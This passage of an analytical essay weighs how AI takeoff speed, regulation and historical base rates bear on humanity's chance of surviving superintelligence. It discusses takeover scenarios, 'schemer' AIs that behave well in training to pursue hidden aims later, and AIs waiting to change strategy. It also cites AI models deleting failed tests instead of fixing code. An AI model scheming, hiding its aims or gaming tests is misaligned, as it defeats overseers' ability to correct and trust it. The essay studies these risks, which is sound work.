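The argument about costs applies better to audits than to the waiting period, which delays only significantly more capable frontier models. A firm that adapts a small model for an insurance office would not have to wait. But a startup building its first frontier model might have to pay for the same audits as Anthropic with a fraction of the revenue, and lawmakers might later extend the rules to smaller models. Sacks is also right that Anthropic has an interest in how the rules turn out. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which is much more favourable to regulation, raises a related worry about letting the industry police itself, since Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

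Liability is a weak substitute for rules when the possible harm is extreme, because courts usually award damages after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation.

Vinge raised a more fundamental objection in 1993, that competition defeats bans. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages. The Soviet Union provided evidence for this when it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which continued for about two decades.

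The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere worked better among the countries that signed it, partly because other countries can detect the fallout. AI development is somewhere between the two. A very large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and specialised chips that few factories can make, but a small group of researchers with a better training method is easy to hide. As software becomes more efficient, a country also needs fewer chips to train a dangerous model.

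Vinge was also writing about bans, which have to last indefinitely. A country can delay its own AI development without losing the race if the delay is shorter than its lead. An American law could make all American companies wait together, which would remove much of the pressure they put on one another, but it would not bind China. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, which is close to Vinge's reasoning, but he also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips and holding talks with it on safety.

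Lifland agrees that the American lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks people need. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. One country might therefore be able to gain enough time by law, despite Vinge's objection, if making an AI's aims trustworthy takes only a few extra months. If it takes many years, his objection holds for any country acting alone, and people could gain the time only through an agreement that the United States and China both keep.

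## Why a faster takeoff might or might not be deadlier

People who want the United States and China to slow AI down together assume that a slower takeoff would be safer. In his 1998 replies, Vinge still expected the change to be extremely fast, but he hoped for a slow takeoff, which he wrote "would be ever so much safer". He feared that countries or smaller groups might yet use weapons of mass destruction, though he thought even this would probably do little to slow technical progress. He worried more about a fast takeoff during an arms race, which he called "one of the few really deadly developments".

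A faster takeoff is deadlier only if it makes an AI's aims more likely to be bad, or makes people less able to survive an AI whose aims are bad. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon and aimed to help people flourish, the speed would frighten people, but their future would be very good.

### Alignment research that falls behind

Alignment research might not keep up with a fast takeoff. Speed alone wouldn't cause this, because AI could speed up alignment research too. Suppose that, at today's pace, researchers would need four years to get from human-level AI to a superintelligence that could overpower everybody, and three years to learn how to align it. In a slow takeoff at that pace, they learn to align it with a year to spare. If AI makes both kinds of research twelve times as fast, they learn in three months, with one month to spare. But if AI makes alignment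 research only four times as fast, they need nine months, and the superintelligence still arrives after four.

There is some reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A laboratory can score a new training method on thousands of tests overnight, but nobody has a test that shows whether a very capable AI would behave well if it could get away with behaving badly. People would have to judge much of the alignment work themselves, no faster than they do now.

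Greenblatt is still fairly hopeful. Commenting on *The Problem* (2025), by Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, he thought it plausible that people would have at least six months to a year in which AI was very helpful for safety research. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. One of the essay's contributors replied that AI might help less with safety than with making AI more capable, and that there might be just as much safety work to do.

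A slower takeoff would let people do more of the alignment research themselves and rely less on AI systems they couldn't yet trust. Some people who are relatively optimistic about avoiding AI takeover also want to slow the takeoff for reasons like this. MacAskill wrote in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he was more optimistic than many about avoiding takeover, but he also pointed to his own writing on the need to slow the intelligence explosion.

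### A lead that nobody can close

In a fast takeoff, a short head start could become an enormous lead in ability. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of its closest rival. If AI ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 19 percent more able than its rival's. If it doubles every week, the leader's AI is about 8,000 times as able. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects something closer to the second case. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly in an "utterly unprepared" world.

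In describing how such an AI might use its lead, Bensinger and colleagues imagine it as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing nearly 200 years of thinking each week. They accept that waiting for experiments would slow the AI down, but they expect it to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. They also expect it to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which can multiply and run experiments much faster than anything on a human scale.

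The argument depends heavily on those small machines, and More and Yudkowsky disagreed about much the same thing. If the AI can't quickly build an industry from microbes, its lead is mostly in ideas and cyberattacks, and it still needs people to keep the power on.

A slow takeoff would probably leave several AI systems with similar abilities, which might stop one another from seizing power. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, points out in *More Was Possible* (2025) that even in *AI 2027*, a rather extreme forecast, several competing AIs become more capable over years. She thinks this would give people plenty of chances to catch them misbehaving. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the competition mostly makes things harder, because it keeps the developers racing.

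Having several AIs also doesn't guarantee that any of them would protect people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, write in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that there could be thousands of superhuman AIs, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed. Many of these AIs might be copies of the same few models and so want the same thing. A balance of power between AIs would help people only if at least one side wanted people alive or still needed them.

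### Rivals who can't afford to wait

In Vinge's story about an arms race, both states believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins for good. Whether they are right depends partly on how fast the takeoff is. A developer who spends an extra month on safety tests may lose some customers in a slow takeoff, but might lose the whole race in a fast one. In a fast takeoff, each developer therefore has a strong reason to skip the tests and knows that its rivals do too.

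But an extremely fast takeoff might leave no time for a race. If one laboratory unexpectedly built superintelligence over a weekend, nobody else could respond by taking bigger risks. Racing is most dangerous when everybody expects a fast takeoff, as in Vinge's story.

A slow takeoff leaves more time for treaties, but also for other countries to join the race and for spies to steal from those in the lead. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that advocates of caution win an argument in a president's office, but foreign intelligence services later steal a copy of the AI, and people who are more reckless run it.

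### Only one real test

Engineers usually get difficult things to work by failing, finding out why and trying again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that they might have no time for this in a fast takeoff. MIRI thinks they couldn't rely on it in a slow takeoff either, because a failure with a real superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

MIRI hardly mentions speed in the rest of its case. Companies want AI that can finish long and difficult projects, so they train it to pursue goals persistently. But training rewards whatever behaviour works, and the goals an AI ends up with may only resemble the ones its makers intended. Bensinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate well and left descendants, but the taste for sugar and fat it gave them now leads people to junk food. Like Hawking, MIRI expects an AI with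 almost any goal to seek resources and try to survive. MIRI thinks that if such an AI were much more capable than humanity, it would care about people about as much as builders care about the crabgrass on a construction site.

On this view, a slow takeoff mostly changes when the catastrophe happens. Collier objects that the book's confident conclusion depends on a fast takeoff, for which it offers little argument. She thinks the claim that humanity gets only "one shot" makes sense if superintelligence is so different from earlier AI that people can learn nothing about it by studying earlier AI. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she thinks people get more than one shot.

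Harms answers that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their takeover story around an AI that can't improve itself much until after people have lost control. He compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. People have learned a lot from launching spacecraft, but they still get only one attempt at deflecting it. Collier replies that she used the language of an intelligence explosion too loosely, but she still holds that the book's story needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it.

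People had a similar argument in the comments on *The Problem*, which states that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human. Greenblatt asked for a citation and listed chess, Go, mathematics and programming among the counterexamples. Harms agreed that the sentence was hyperbolic, since chess programs took about 40 years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He offered to change the sentence to say that people usually can't compete within "just a handful of years". Mathematics may turn out to fit this revised claim, since AI has now solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

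Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that the milder sentence would complicate the whole argument. If AI stays near human level for several years before superintelligence arrives, people will have seen that AI is a huge deal and had time to study systems that misbehave, and they may have human-level AI to help with research and security. He thought the essay's conclusion depended on a very fast takeoff without saying so. One of the essay's contributors answered that a three-year window might not change much, and that people who planned to use it were too confident about what it would look like.

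Yudkowsky denied that a gradual takeoff avoids the problem. He imagined a city that raises a dragon. However much its people learn from the baby dragon, it will one day be strong enough to burn the city down, and they will then find out whether those lessons still apply. He thought this would be true whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow up, and even if there were a hundred dragons with different owners.

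Shlegeris accepted that some risk always remains at this step, but he saw no argument that it was large. For comparison, a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. He suggested that what matters is the gap between the level of ability at which AI starts wanting to take over and the level at which it could. If AI wants to take over long before it can, people may catch it plotting, try remedies and see which ones work. If the ability comes long before the desire, they have very capable helpers that aren't plotting against them.

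The danger is greatest when the two levels of ability are close together, and a fast takeoff shortens the time between them. If four doublings separate the levels, people have four years to use the gap when ability doubles every year, but only four weeks when it doubles every week.

Yudkowsky replied with his own hypothetical numbers. If two dozen things change between AI that can't kill everybody and AI that can, attentive researchers might see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, but they would encounter the last six for the first time when a mistake was fatal. He also doubted that companies would use extra time well. In 2025, AI models were already deleting tests their code had failed instead of fixing the code, and nobody had halted development to solve the problem.

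Yudkowsky is right that a slow takeoff doesn't remove the untested step. But it can make the step smaller, because people would already have worked with an AI nearly as capable as the dangerous one. His two dozen changes would then come a few at a time, and people could survive some of the surprises and learn from them. His doubt about the companies is harder to answer, because extra time helps only if they are willing to stop when a test goes badly.

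### How a slow takeoff could go wrong

A slow takeoff also gives people time to become dependent on AI. Bensinger and colleagues expect that the more the world economy relies on AI, the more it will cost to switch off the most advanced systems. A government that discovered a dangerous flaw in a system might shut it down within a day if few people relied on it, but would probably ask for further study first if hospitals, banks and power grids had relied on it for eight years.

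Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, people lose much of their bargaining power. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, as has been true of some oil-rich states. The problem can also spread between institutions, for example if companies that have grown rich on AI use their money to shape the law.

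This could happen without an AI seizing power or anyone making an obvious mistake, because each company or country that kept people in charge of decisions might lose to one that didn't.

Christiano described two other slow failures in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In the first, AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which gradually drifts away from what they want. The police might reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer. Eventually, people can no longer work out how to correct the system. In the second, which develops over years but ends suddenly, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while this is useful to them, but then a war, a natural disaster or some other shock makes many of them fail or turn on people at about the same time.

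The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a sudden takeover by a superintelligence a decisive risk. She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption, slowly weaken society until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. People who watch only for decisive risks could miss accumulative ones, because none of the smaller harms looks like an existential threat by itself.

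Most of these slow dangers lead more directly to disempowerment than to extinction. In the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would die out only if something else happened, such as an AI economy outbidding them for land and energy until they couldn't feed themselves. Before then, they would have many opportunities to change course. They might miss them all, but a takeoff lasting days might not give them any. The slow dangers are therefore a good reason to stay careful during a slow takeoff, but not to prefer a fast one. Vinge thought that if takeoff was slow, working out what superhuman minds might be like would be "a matter of life and death", presumably because people would have time to use what they learned.

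### Whether delay makes a later takeoff faster

People could also turn a slow takeoff into a fast one by trying to delay it. If a law stops companies from training more capable models while factories keep making chips, the chips pile up. When the law ends, companies can use them all at once. Researchers call this unused capacity an overhang. The LessWrong article *AI takeoff* lists large overhangs among the factors Yudkowsky thinks make a fast takeoff more likely.

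In 1993, Vinge gave a reason to expect an overhang even without a law. He thought the software for a thinking machine would take many false starts, so it would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a human brain. The first machine with human-level software could then run faster than a person.

A longer delay would have a larger effect. If computing power keeps growing threefold a year, as Kwa estimates, laboratories would end a three-year ban on training with 27 times as much computing power as they had at the start. By Greenblatt's formula, their research would restart at more than four times its old speed, even if the researchers were no better. A 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposes would increase computing power by only about 30 percent, which is a weak reason to oppose the wait.

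A longer ban could avoid most of the problem by covering chips as well. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. According to Collier, mainstream safety organisations think such rules are unworkable and would wreck the world economy. Harms doubts the economic harm, since eight of these chips cost over $200,000 and few people keep them at home. Even without limits on chips, companies might buy fewer of them if they couldn't train better models. Alignment research could also continue during the ban, so people might face a faster takeoff but be much better prepared for it.

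### Why a superintelligence might spare people

A superintelligence with different aims from people's might leave them alive even if they lost all influence over it. But an AI that kept building factories and power plants would eventually cover the farmland or overheat the planet. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that if AI kept full power, such industrial expansion would kill everyone unless the AI had a motive to keep people alive. People would therefore survive only if the AI didn't want the resources they live on or had a reason to hold back.

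Nielsen suggested in 1998 that a superintelligence might prefer some niche that people don't occupy. Humans and bacteria both have a fair claim to be the dominant species on Earth, and they coexist because they mostly aren't competing for the same things. Vinge found the idea plausible, and suggested that superintelligences might like the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. Unfortunately, he added, there might still be "second and third rate superhumans stuck in our domains".

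The comparison with bacteria is also less comforting than it looks, since bacteria survive partly because people can't get rid of them. They live in boiling springs and deep underground, and they evolve resistance to antibiotics. Humans are more vulnerable because they need breathable air, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that a superintelligence would spare the Earth only if it wanted to, however little it lost by doing so. Yudkowsky is responding to some people's argument that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence wouldn't need the Earth at all. He imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap so that daylight still reached the Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. Bernard Arnault had a fortune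 of $170 billion, and the same share of that would be $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford to.

People might try to buy the sunlight instead. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country ends up with the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

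Ricardo's argument compares trade with no trade, and leaves out the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. It also assumes that the Sylvanians can earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work was worth less than the hay they ate, and many were slaughtered. An AI might be able to make more of what it wants from an acre of land than it could get by trading with the people who live there.

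*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers a more hopeful comparison. Humans could wipe out bees, which sometimes sting people, but protect them because they pollinate crops. It also describes wolves that live peacefully among baboons and leave their young alone, apparently because the baboons help them find rodents. Such arrangements last only while the stronger party has no easier way to get what it wants. A superintelligence would probably need human workers to run power stations and make chips at first, then need them less as it built robots. A slow takeoff would extend the time when it needed people, giving them longer to bargain.

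People would be safer with an AI that cared about them even slightly. Christiano argued in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that killing everyone would gain an AI perhaps only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. He thought keeping the Earth habitable while it expanded would be a bigger sacrifice, but that the delay would probably be closer to a month than a year. An AI that valued human lives at all might accept that delay.

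Yudkowsky replies that this argument depends entirely on the AI caring about people. If somebody knew how to make an AI care, the size of the solar system wouldn't matter, because 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. A little concern might also not be enough to protect people, because an AI that liked something about them might prefer to make its own version. People who enjoyed the company of wolves bred dogs, and there are now several hundred million dogs but only about a quarter of a million wolves.

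If several AIs were racing one another in a fast takeoff, competition could lead them to stop sparing people, just as it could lead developers to skip safety tests. A superintelligence with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a month to keep the oceans from boiling, but an AI in a race might lose to one that didn't wait.

Vinge's 1993 essay mentions a last reason, Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A superintelligence can't be sure that it is the most powerful mind there will ever be. It might meet an older one from another star, or build a successor that outgrows it. If minds at every level generally followed the rule, each would be safer, so a superintelligence has some reason to hope that they do.

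It is much less clear why following the rule would make anyone else follow it. A stronger mind might never find out how the AI had treated people, or might not care, but the AI would definitely lose whatever resources it left to humans. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, but said that the benefit of following it was very hard to explain and that most of his friends didn't believe it. He thought that if people could follow the rule, that might be some evidence that such kindness is plausible in this universe, though their treatment of chickens and pigs suggests that they mostly don't follow it.

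## Where a starting estimate of survival could come from

Anyone estimating the probability that people would survive a superintelligence needs a starting number before building a detailed model of takeoff or of what the AI would want. The reasons it might spare people don't provide that number, and experts who answer surveys have the same problem. A forecaster who thinks the outcome can't be foreseen might treat every possibility as equally likely. One who thinks the past is some guide might look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability, or base rate.

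### Why ignorance doesn't mean 50 percent

If nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do, people may seem to have a 50 percent chance of surviving, because they will either survive or not. This estimate relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give every outcome the same probability unless they have a reason to favour one.

However, the estimate depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Giving equal odds to extinction, disempowerment and continued human control makes survival two-thirds likely, since people are alive in two of the three. Splitting extinction into four causes, such as war, disease, hunger and heat, makes six outcomes, and survival falls to one-third. If ten companies each build a superintelligence, and each superintelligence independently has an even chance of killing everybody, people have about a one in a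 thousand chance of surviving. None of these estimates uses more information about AI than the others.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, illustrates the problem with a puzzle from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He asked how likely a straight line drawn at random across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Choosing the line's two ends at random gives one-third. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the line through it at right angles to the radius gives one-half. Choosing the line's midpoint at random inside the circle gives one-quarter. Each answer is correct for its method, and "at random" has no definite meaning until somebody picks a method.

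The post's author would rather give no probability than say 50 percent. A commenter objected by proposing a bet, to be settled in some other world where the bettor is in no danger. The bettor wins a billion dollars if people survive superintelligence and loses one cent if they don't. Almost anyone would take that bet, which shows only that they think the chance of survival is higher than about one in 100 billion. But less generous bets would narrow the range, and a government deciding whether to allow a new AI is making a bet of this kind whether or not it writes down a number. The government may also have some evidence to go on. As Nielsen pointed out in 1998, one unpredictable outcome can be much more likely than another.

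### Counting possible aims

Pessimists also reason from ignorance, using the counting argument. A superintelligence could have any of a vast number of aims, and only a tiny fraction of them would allow humans to survive. So unless training strongly favours those aims, the AI will probably end up with one that would not.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, made a similar argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training so that they can pursue other aims later. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific aims to score well in training. A schemer could have almost any aim, because scoring well would help it pursue that aim later, so there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers.

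Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways get most of the sums wrong. Somebody counting possibilities would therefore expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learned to add.

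Tom Goldstein and colleagues found networks that fail in this way by deliberately rewarding bad performance on new examples. These networks got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids them, even though many are close to the networks it finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible bad networks does not indicate how often training produces one, and they put the chance of AI systems spontaneously becoming schemers at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

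Belrose and Pope also consider a way to rescue the principle of indifference. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two centimetres. Half the cubes have sides shorter than one centimetre if all lengths are equally likely, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally likely. The philosopher Michael Huemer would start from the length, because a cube's length explains its volume. By the same rule, people could treat an AI's possible goals as equally likely if its goals explained its behaviour. Belrose and Pope think its behaviour explains its goals, because a goal is a convenient summary of how an AI behaves. They therefore consider the behaviour in its training data a better guide than a list of everything it might want.

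In the comments, defenders of the counting argument replied that the count should give simpler possibilities more weight. Addition is a far simpler rule than 100 million arbitrary answers, so the corrected argument predicts that the network will learn to add. It might still predict bad aims, because concern for people is complicated and many simpler aims don't involve people at all. Testing on new sums would also expose a network that can't add, whereas a capable schemer would still give the right answers when tested.

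Small changes to training can sometimes correct a program's aim, though. In a 2023 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a program learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at that end. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels fixed this. But the program wasn't capable of pretending to pursue the coin, so the study is weaker evidence about an AI that could pretend.

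*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares training to evolution. Hardly any of the possible sets of genes that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would also give it legs, yet most animals that clever have legs because natural selection favoured them. Nobody knows how hard it would be to design training that favours human survival as reliably. One defender of counting, using numbers they admitted were invented, put the chance that a network is friendly at practically zero for a random network, around 20 percent after pretraining, and maybe 50 percent after the training that follows. Even this estimate depends almost entirely on judging what training does.

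The counting argument alone also couldn't give a probability of extinction, because an AI with bad aims might leave people alive, and an AI that never schemed might still kill everyone by openly pursuing a badly chosen objective.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find base rates instead. He collected several kinds of past event that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. For some he estimated how often the event led to extinction or something like it, and for others how large a share of resources the newcomer took. These are his extinction figures for a period of fifty years:

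| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost to a newly capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Other alleged threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Accidents with AI so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
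| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

He gives the most weight to the species class, followed by other extinction threats. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes, with means between about 0.03 and 4 percent. Most of the classes therefore don't support a chance of doom above 50 percent, though extinction remains a plausible concern.

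The figures for control are much higher. The share of people's present resources that AI would control ranges from 5 to 60 percent, with means of about 16 to 26 percent. These figures come from the share of land that humans use, the share of wealth that governments and companies hold, forecasts of how much work AI could do, and how often major inventions transform society. An AI could control many factories and still run them as people wished, so these aren't estimates of disempowerment. Freitas-Groff expects the total risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between the extinction range and the control range.

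No invention has caused human extinction, and from that record his formula for the inventions class gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of threatening inventions so far. Seven inventions would give about 6 percent and eighty about 0.6 percent, so this estimate also depends on how the cases are divided, for example on whether all nuclear weapons count as one invention or several. In addition, people could only ever observe a record without human extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to observe it.

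### Why the two means differ

The species class starts with humans' effect on other animals. About half of all species of large animals, and two-thirds of their genera (groups of closely related species), died out after humans arrived. Going by present threats, about 16 percent of all mammal species could die out within a century. Freitas-Groff then allows for the possibility that humans are exceptional. As far as he knows, they are the only one of the eight great ape species, or of the roughly 450 primate species, to have driven others to extinction. Averaging the loss of half the large animals over each group gives 6.25 percent per great ape species and 0.11 percent per primate species. He also includes mammals that people took to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters didn't raise it.

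His two means differ by a factor of thirteen because they treat this spread differently. An arithmetic mean adds the figures, so the largest ones dominate. His geometric mean multiplies the odds and takes a root, so one tiny figure can greatly lower the result. The arithmetic mean of 50, 6.25 and 0.11 percent is 19 percent. The corresponding odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011, and the cube root of their product is 0.042, which converts to a geometric mean of 4 percent.

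Figures of zero widen the gap. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would change the world no faster than a biological species does, in which case the figures based on humans drop to zero over fifty years. He gives the other half to the assumption that the pace depends on the amount of computation, in which case those figures count in full. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with the next smallest figure. The result therefore depends partly on what that figure happens to be.

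The arithmetic mean seems the better choice here. If there is a one in three chance that humans are the right comparison, and the risk is 50 percent if they are, the total risk is at least about 17 percent, however small the other figures are. A geometric mean may suit forecasts from people who have each seen different evidence, but most of these figures are calculated from the same evidence, the record of what humans did, using different divisors.

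Large divisors are also hard to justify. They make sense for somebody who doubts that AI would be to people what people are to other animals. Carlsmith pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. But anyone who assumes that AI will become superintelligent has little reason to include the record of gibbons in the average.

Freitas-Groff calls his work rough, and it is. He gives 6.69 and 0.524 percent in his summary, but 8.24 and 0.907 percent in his section on species for what seems to be the same measure. His geometric mean for AI accidents is higher than the highest figure in that class, which is impossible for a real average. (The weights probably don't add up to one.)

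### Mammoths and other humans

Even the figure of 50 percent depends on which animals belong in the class. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, report that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived, a loss of 81 percent. Very few small species died out in the same period. People are about as heavy as the smaller animals that biologists count as megafauna, and they breed slowly, which helped make large animals vulnerable to hunting. But no large wild animal was ever as numerous as people, who number more than eight billion and live on every continent.

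The losses were worst where animals had the least experience of humans. Australia lost every land species of 50 kilograms or more, while Africa and southern Asia, where animals had long lived alongside earlier kinds of human, lost far fewer. A superintelligence would be as new to people as people were to Australia's giant kangaroos. However, the African animals probably had to evolve their defences, whereas people can learn and are already getting some practice with weaker AI.

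Extinction usually took a long time. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that the continent's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, so surviving alongside humans for 10,000 years did not mean that a species was safe. Using this record to forecast the next fifty years requires an assumption about how many years of human hunting correspond to one year of superintelligence, and fossils provide no basis for choosing that number.

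Humans may also not have caused all the extinctions. Svenning and colleagues think the evidence that they did is strong, partly because earlier ice ages were at least as severe and didn't wipe out large animals in this way. But *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks* (2026), a study of South American fossils, calls the evidence there inconclusive. If the climate caused some of the extinctions, 50 percent is too high a figure for the losses caused by humans.

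Other human species look like a closer match than mammoths, since they made tools and competed with our ancestors for the same food. Freitas-Groff's table has no row for them, which is understandable because the extinction rate depends heavily on which species are counted. By a generous count, there have been about eighteen human species, and our ancestors may have helped to wipe out one or two, the Neanderthals and the small people of Flores in Indonesia. That gives a rate of 6 to 11 percent, but most of the eighteen died out before our ancestors could have harmed them. Perhaps four other species were left when *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa around 60,000 years ago. All of them are now extinct, so counting only those gives a rate of 100 percent. Nobody has shown that our ancestors caused all four extinctions, however, and the Neanderthals partly merged with them. Most people outside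 Africa carry about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA.

### Accident and intent

In *Destructive by nature*, Cardini (2025) thinks it very unlikely that Stone Age hunters meant to wipe out any species. He contrasts them with the farmers in Tasmania who systematically persecuted the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator.

Most predators don't wipe out their prey. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, explains that when prey become rare, the predators starve and the prey recover. This limit didn't apply to humans because they could eat something else. It also wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that no longer needed human workers, so humans are a good comparison for it in this respect.

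An agent that plans could be more dangerous than a careless one, or less. Accidents tend to leave survivors in remote places, and an AI that wanted nobody left could go looking for them. But an agent that plans can also notice that a species is disappearing and decide to save it, which hunters who didn't know how many mammoths were left could hardly do. There are now more than 160 times as many European bison as in the early 1960s, largely because people protected them. Wolves also survived a deliberate campaign to get rid of them across most of North America. Much depends on whether the AI wants people alive, and the fossil record provides no evidence about that.

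### How much weight the figures can bear

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the whole approach. They argue that extinction from AI has no reference class, and that animal extinctions are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They are right about both questions, but the species class is some evidence on the narrower question of what tends to happen to the weaker party once a much more capable one has arrived and does as it likes. Freitas-Groff adds that the usual argument for AI risk, that any intelligent agent will seek resources, should apply to intelligent animals too, so their record is a partial test of that argument.

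Estimates based on humanity's past survival are much lower. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, based on how long the human genus has lasted. That is less than 0.006 percent over fifty years, but it excludes human-made dangers, including AI. Steinhardt counts eleven wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, and finds that disasters ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. Extending that pattern to human extinction would give about a 1 percent chance over fifty years, though no disaster in his data came close to killing everyone. No new technology directly caused any of the eleven, but Steinhardt still expects AI to add to the danger because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in large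 groups, much like the epidemics and armies that caused past disasters.

For an AI that is far more capable than people, a several percent starting chance of human extinction is reasonable, and 20 or 30 percent isn't absurd. The record doesn't support starting at 99 percent or at one in a million. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that with no similar extinctions to draw on, people "must fumble in the dark with what we have". Good evidence about an actual AI's aims should therefore quickly outweigh any of these figures.

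Even so, the starting figure would matter for a while. Suppose researchers discover that the leading AI systems all hide their aims, and that this discovery is ten times as likely if people are heading for extinction as if they aren't. Someone who started at 6.69 percent should then put the chance of extinction at about 42 percent, and someone who started at 0.524 percent should put it at about 5 percent. To reach 42 percent, the second person would need evidence about 140 times as likely if people were heading for extinction as if they weren't.

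## How takeoff speed changes estimates of survival

Evidence that takeoff will be fast can also change an estimate of human survival, though often by less than people expect. To see by how much, assume that somebody does build a superintelligence, and call the takeoff fast if it is shorter than human response time and slow if it isn't. A person's overall estimate is then a weighted average of the two cases:

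P(survive) = P(fast) · P(survive if fast) + P(slow) · P(survive if slow)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a forecaster thinks people would have a 60 percent chance of surviving a fast takeoff and a 90 percent chance of surviving a slow one. If she gives a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance, her overall estimate of survival is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If she raises that chance to 60 percent after seeing new evidence, her estimate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 72 percent.

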